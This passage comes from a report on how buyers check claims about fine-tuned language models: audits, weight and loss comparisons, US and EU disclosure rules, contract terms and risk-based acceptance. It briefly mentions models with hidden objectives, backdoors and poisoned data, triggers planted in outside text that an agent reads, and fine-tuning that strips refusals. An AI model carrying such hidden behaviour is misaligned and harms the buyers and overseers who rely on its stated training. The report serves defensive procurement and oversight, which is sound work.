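The fifth step is easy to leave out, but without it a vendor could show the auditor a clean dataset that it never used. If repeating the training is too expensive, the auditor can at least run the loss test on a random sample of the dataset to check whether the model was probably trained on it.

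The auditor should have both the weights and the data, since only the teams that had both found the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment. The agreement should let the auditor report a bad result to the buyer without the vendor's approval. A buyer that relies on a report the vendor commissioned should ask who chose the auditor and who set the questions.

An audit can fail if the vendor's records are false or incomplete. A careful forger could invent logs, and the auditor can't interview a contractor whom the vendor never mentions. Small vendors may also find the cost of an audit hard to justify for one sale, although several buyers could share a report.

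### Claims, checks and remaining doubts

| Vendor's claim | Check | Can a buyer get it today? | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the file we released" | Compare the hash and verify the signature | Yes | Whether an intruder used the vendor's account, and whether the training was sound |
| "The file can't run code" | Accept only safetensors, and review any separate code | Yes | How the model behaves |
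| "We built it on this base" | Compare the weights with that exact base | Yes, with both sets of weights | Teacher models and synthetic data |
| "We trained one rank-16 adapter and merged nothing else" | Subtract the base and count the strong directions | Yes, with both sets of weights | What the changes do |
| "We didn't train on your documents" | Compare losses, or look for a planted number | Yes, if the model returns probabilities | Texts that the vendor paraphrased or used only lightly |
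| "We trained it only to review contracts" | Examine the differences in activations | Yes, with a specialist and both sets of weights | Subjects hidden by varied training data |
| "It has no backdoor" | Run a scanner, and limit what the model can reach | Only in part | Any backdoor unlike those the scanner's makers tried |
| "This dataset produced this model" | An auditor repeats the training | Only if the vendor agrees and kept the records | A small number of added or removed examples |
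| "Our hardware or a cryptographic proof confirms the training" | Verify the signed statement or proof | Rarely for hardware, and not yet for proofs of language-model training | Whether the data were lawful, accurate and free of poison |
| "A lawyer checked one in ten notes" | A confidential auditor inspects the log | Yes, if the vendor agrees | Whether someone invented the log |

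## What law and contracts let a buyer require

An auditor can inspect a vendor's training records only if the vendor kept them and agrees to show them, so a buyer needs a way to require both. Laws and procurement rules in the United States and the European Union help some buyers, but most of these rules concern the base model or the buyer's own data, and few cover what the vendor added. A private company that buys an adapter will usually need a contract that requires the vendor to disclose what it added.

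### Federal purchases under M-26-04

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, sent agencies a memorandum numbered M-26-04. It carries out an executive order under which the language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls these requirements the Unbiased AI Principles. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), OMB's director told agencies to request at least four things from every vendor of a language model:

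- the acceptable use policy, which the model's original developer usually writes
- model, system or data cards
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Only the cards are likely to describe the training. They often summarize the training process and give some benchmark scores, but the memorandum sets no minimum content. A card of 238 words, the median length on Hugging Face, would apparently comply.

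An agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it, for example if the public will use the model. It can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the system prompt, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training outside the United States. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what the vendor added to change the outputs. The memorandum gives fine-tuning as an example.

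In M-26-04, the question about added controls comes closest to what a buyer of a fine-tuned model needs, but agencies don't have to ask it, and a vendor could answer it without describing its data. A vendor might also consider itself the developer. Cursor launched Composer 2 under its own name without mentioning Kimi, so an agency might have learned more by asking about training abroad.

Additional requests should bear directly on the two principles, so M-26-04 is a poor basis for asking about data licences or who could add training examples. But Vought lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly to compare offers if the solicitation lists the relevant factors, so an agency that cares about lineage should list it there. The memorandum also advises agencies to make the chosen requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses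 to correct a violation.

Where practicable, agencies should not compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, but the best checks on a model's lineage need the weights. If the vendor delivers the model as files, the agency already has the weights, so there is no conflict. For an online model, an agency could have an independent auditor compare the weights with those of the claimed base model and report only the result.

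The mandatory requirements don't cover models under a free, open-source licence, but agencies should still have a procedure for checking them before use. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What the GSA clause adds

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy commercial products. Its clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and government data go into or come out of the model.

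The contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists subcontractors' attestations and documented due diligence among the ways to show compliance. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the vetting is meant to establish that a subcontractor can handle government data. A subcontractor with good security certificates could therefore pass even if nobody knew which examples its model was trained on.

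The duties also extend only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that an Nvidia executive argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That approach makes sense for data security, but the clause places no duties on a base developer that publishes its weights and never sees the government's data, even though that developer knows more about the pretraining than anyone else.

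The clause is more useful after the purchase, because it sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and incidents.

| Event | Contractor's deadline |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days before the change |
| Upstream provider retires a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |
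| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| Incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

A contractor can give notice of weaker safeguards only if it knows about them, so a vendor that ships a new adapter without testing it may honestly report nothing. It is also unclear whether a new adapter on the same base model counts as adding or replacing a model.

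Legal 500 notes that when a base model is retired, the contractor must make best efforts to provide access to the successor model. An adapter vendor then has to retrain or convert its adapter, which leaves the government with a new product that has no test results.

Contractors must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requests or requirements. This presumably includes a base model that its developer tuned to satisfy content rules in its home country. A fine-tuner may not know about this tuning, so it needs to ask the base developer before signing the contract.

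The clause treats open models differently according to how much their developers have published. Outsiders can inspect the architecture, weights, code and datasets of a fully open model, while an open-weight model gives them the weights but not the training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass the requirements on foreign origin, ownership and control down to fully open models, but FedScoop reports that open-weight models get no such exception. This gives vendors some reason to choose a base with published training data. But under the clause's definition, a fully open model that a vendor fine-tunes on secret data is no longer fully open.

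The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. Private buyers would benefit from including both rights in their contracts.

### Whether the clause has changed M-26-04

GSA's June draft of the clause required contractors to ensure that their models were truthful and neutral, and expressly banned introducing partisan bias through training data or fine-tuning. The final version requires only reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq. The clause has not relaxed what agencies must ask for.

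The executive order still binds agencies. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles. The clause does not remove an agency's duty under M-26-04 to request the four minimum items.

Memorandum M-26-04 also covers more purchases than the GSA clause, which does not apply when the language model is only incidental to the product. Under the memorandum, agencies must also request information about models built into other software. Some departments have their own instructions as well, and the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) issued an acquisition letter on the memorandum in May.

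### What the EU's AI Act gives a buyer

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

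These providers must supply documentation, without waiting for a request, to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII of the Act lists the required contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, instructions for integration, the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected that data. More detailed technical documentation, listed in Annex XI, goes only to the authorities.

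A law firm that builds its own contract-review system around a model could claim the Annex XII documents, but a firm that buys a finished tool generally could not. The duty to supply them falls on the provider of the general-purpose model, which for LexiReview is the developer of Alder. The documents would therefore describe the base model and leave out the 18,400 clauses.

The Commission exempts developers of free and open-source models from having to provide the downstream documentation if the weights, architecture and usage information are public, the licence allows free use and modification, and the model poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models). These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

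A fine-tuner becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Commission's guidelines set this threshold. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Freshfields, a fine-tuner that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP instead, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

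Few adapters come anywhere near this. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose LexiReview's vendor trained an 8-billion-weight model three times through 18,400 examples of 500 tokens each:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 18,400 × 500) ≈ 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP

The lower fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 25,000 times as much.

Composer 2 is a possible exception. If Kimi accounted for a quarter of the total computation, as Cursor said, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the original and was far over the threshold. Cursor would then owe documentation for its own part if it placed the model on the EU market. (The calculation fails if the quarter referred to something else, and press accounts disagreed about that.)

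A fine-tuner that exceeds the computation threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, which is the information a buyer most wants. But computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning can change a model. A vendor could remove most of a model's refusals by training it on a handful of examples, and would not have to document the change.

### The published training-data summaries

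Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could enforce this from 2 August 2026, and Slaughter and May put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a vendor that builds on an older base model may have no summary to pass on.

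In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no proper training data summaries from the leading developers. It reviewed five summaries for other models, and four passed. Enforcement then seems to have led to more summaries. In August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its continuing tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64.

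The grades improved much less than the numbers. For usefulness, 11 of the 64 summaries got a B+ or better, 26 a C or C+, and 27 a D+ or worse. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Several of the best summaries came from small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

The August review gives some reasons for the low grades. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without saying which version they used. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for this list. Some described their filters with phrases such as "may use", which makes it unclear whether they applied those filters. Google covered whole families of models in one document, so a fine-tuner might not be able to tell whether the summary described its base model.

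The tracker also lists 46 models that AIAL thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. They include IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, even though IBM had the highest score in the 2025 Transparency Index. AIAL calls this list preliminary and says summaries are hard to find, so a buyer should ask the vendor before concluding that none exists. Composer 2 isn't on any of the tracker's lists.

A buyer can use a good summary to check the vendor's claims about its base model. But no summary describes the fine-tuning unless the fine-tuner is itself a provider.

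### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, expressly covers ordinary fine-tuning. It requires the developer of a generative AI system to post information about the training data on its website before making the system available to the public in California. Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance, regardless of how much computation it uses.

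The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets. The summary must cover their sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. LexiReview's vendor would have had to disclose much of what the law firm obtained only by asking.

But the law allows general ranges for the size of a dataset and doesn't require the name of the model that generated synthetic data. It applies to systems for use by members of the public, so a vendor that sells only to businesses may argue that it is exempt. The law also sets no penalty of its own.

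xAI sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025, arguing that the required disclosures would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, so a buyer shouldn't rely only on AB 2013 disclosures.

### Contract terms that fill the gaps

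Public disclosure rules also depend on someone checking the disclosures, a weakness that Shen and colleagues emphasise. A buyer can do some of the checking itself if the contract gives it the right. These terms would cover most of what the laws leave out:

| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The written description of the training and tests is true and complete for the file with the stated hash |
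| Updates | Every new checkpoint, adapter, chat template or system prompt comes with notice, a new hash and fresh test results |
| Records | The vendor keeps the data, settings, logs and saved checkpoints for the life of the product and two years after |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect the records in confidence and report the findings to the buyer |
| Incidents | The vendor reports any discovered poisoning, backdoor, intrusion or false statement within 72 hours |
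| Customer data | The vendor doesn't train on the buyer's material without written permission |
| Exit | The buyer gets its data back in a standard format, and the vendor deletes any weights trained on them |

The accuracy term, usually called a warranty, works only if the description is as specific as LexiReview's second one. The contract should also state that the description is material, as M-26-04 recommends for agencies, so that a false statement is grounds for termination and a refund.

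A vendor can reasonably give an unconditional warranty about its own work. For the base model, it can promise only that it asked the developer, passed on the answers and knows of nothing that contradicts them. If the buyer insists on an unconditional warranty about pretraining, an honest vendor may refuse to sign what a careless one would accept. A warranty from a company with no money is also worth little, so the buyer still needs to test the model.

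Tying updates to the hash avoids arguments about which changes are material. The buyer should have the right to stay on the old version, perhaps for 30 days, while it repeats its tests. With an online service, the vendor should state the hash of the checkpoint it has loaded, although the buyer will usually be unable to verify it.

Record-keeping has to start before training, but it takes little storage for an adapter. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model might occupy 80 megabytes, so 20 saved checkpoints would need 1.6 gigabytes. The 18,400 clauses would add well under one gigabyte, and the vendor needs to record only the name and hash of the base model.

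The exit term can conflict with the records term if the training data include the buyer's documents. GSA's clause requires contractors to delete government data and custom fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A private contract could require the vendor to delete the documents and the weights trained on them but keep hashes, settings and test results. The buyer may also want a copy of a custom adapter before the vendor deletes it.

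The incident term needs a broader trigger than the one in GSA's clause, which covers incidents that may affect government data. A buyer would want to know that a vendor had found 100 poisoned examples in its training set, even if the vendor decided that no customer's data were at risk.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes an AI Controls Matrix that assigns security controls separately to model providers, application providers and customers. A buyer can use it to check that someone is responsible for each task. Such catalogues mostly cover whether a vendor has a documented process, so a vendor could do well on one while documenting little about a particular adapter. The terms above are narrower, but they tie the vendor's promises to one file.

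### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence a company needs depends on how much harm a hidden fault could do. For example, it shouldn't demand an audit for a tool that suggests wording for internal emails. The table lists the minimum evidence for three common uses.

| | Internal drafting | Customer-facing advice | Agent holding credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Base model, exact version, licence and hash | The same, with a comparison of the weights if the vendor delivers files | The same, with a signature and a comparison of the weights by the buyer or an auditor |
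| Training | A short description that marks its gaps | Every field in full, and a random sample of the data | The same, and an auditor's report on who could add examples |
| Tests | The buyer's own test on a few hundred real tasks | Accuracy, false alarms and refusals, compared with the base | The same, with every tool call recorded and made-up confidential content among the prompts |
| Contract | Accuracy and customer-data terms | All the terms above | All the terms above, and a right to suspend use at once |
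| Safeguards in use | An employee reads every draft | Employees review a sample of answers | Narrow credentials, and human approval for payments, deletions and outside messages |

In the earlier example with invented figures, a vendor's refusal to describe its training data, even under a confidentiality agreement, raised the chance of a serious hidden problem from 5% to 32%, while an answer lowered it to 0.6%. Multiplying each chance by the loss from such a problem gives the expected loss. The loss figures here are also invented.

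| Use | Loss if there is a problem | Expected loss after a refusal | Expected loss after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting | $5,000 | $1,600 | $30 |
| Customer-facing advice | $100,000 | $32,000 | $600 |
| Agent holding credentials | $2,000,000 | $640,000 | $12,000 |

If the product is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the buyer can accept the drafting tool despite the refusal. The advice tool isn't worth buying as it stands, but if having an employee approve every answer cut the possible loss to $20,000, the expected loss would fall to $6,400. The buyer should reject the agent, because even if read-only credentials cut the possible loss to $100,000, the expected loss would be $32,000.

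An answer from the vendor doesn't make the unrestricted agent safe to buy either. If half of the problem vendors also answer, the chance of a problem after an answer is about 3%, and the expected loss is $60,000. Read-only credentials reduce that loss to $3,000, so the buyer should restrict the agent however open the vendor has been.

The response should also depend on what is missing and why.

| What the vendor doesn't supply | Internal drafting | Customer-facing advice | Agent holding credentials |
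|---|---|---|---|
| The base model's identity, even in confidence | Restrict to text that isn't confidential | Reject | Reject |
| Data sources, withheld even from an auditor | Accept if the buyer's tests go well | Restrict: an employee approves every answer | Reject |
| Data sources, never recorded | Accept if the buyer's tests go well | Restrict until a version with records is ready | Reject |
| A comparison of refusals with the base | Accept if only employees use it | Restrict to a trial until someone runs the test | Restrict to a trial without real credentials |
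| The base developer's pretraining data | Accept | Accept | Restrict what the agent can reach |

The same law firm could give LexiReview all three responses, depending on the use. The firm's lawyers can use it for first drafts, since they read every contract anyway and lose only some time to false alarms. The firm shouldn't offer it to clients as a chatbot until the vendor repairs the weakened refusals. If LexiReview ran as an agent that reads the other side's contracts and sends email, it would take in text from outsiders, who could include a trigger. The firm should reject that use unless the vendor accepts an audit, and limit the agent's access even then.

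### Whether small buyers and vendors can manage this

Many buyers can't negotiate. A ten-person firm that subscribes to an online service usually has to accept the standard terms or go without. Even the US government has had to compromise. GSA's March draft would have banned AI components from foreign developers, but the agency dropped the ban after industry criticism.

Small buyers can still choose a vendor that already publishes a good description, or use a well-documented base with no adapter if it performs nearly as well. They can restrict what the model can access, which doesn't require anyone's permission. They can also pool their demands with other buyers, though the answers to the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet show that a shared form isn't enough. The form would probably work better if its users had agreed which answers would stop a purchase.

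The burden on small vendors is a more serious objection. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its upstream AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though its only agreement with that provider was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate. BSA, a software trade association, also argued that companies offering someone else's model probably could not comply. PSC (2026), which represents federal contractors, called the proposed duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

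These are good reasons not to make a small vendor guarantee what its suppliers did, but much weaker reasons to excuse it from describing its own work. Size doesn't appear to be the main obstacle, since small teams earned some of the highest grades for their EU summaries, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness on every one of their summaries graded so far. But several of those small teams had chosen openly available data from the start, so they had fewer secrets to protect than a vendor with data-licensing contracts.

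A vendor can write one description and reuse it for every customer. Running a few hundred refusal prompts on two checkpoints also takes little time. An audit costs more, but the buyer could pay for it and recover the cost if the auditor finds a material false statement. If no one will pay, the buyer can still use the model for work that doesn't require an audit.
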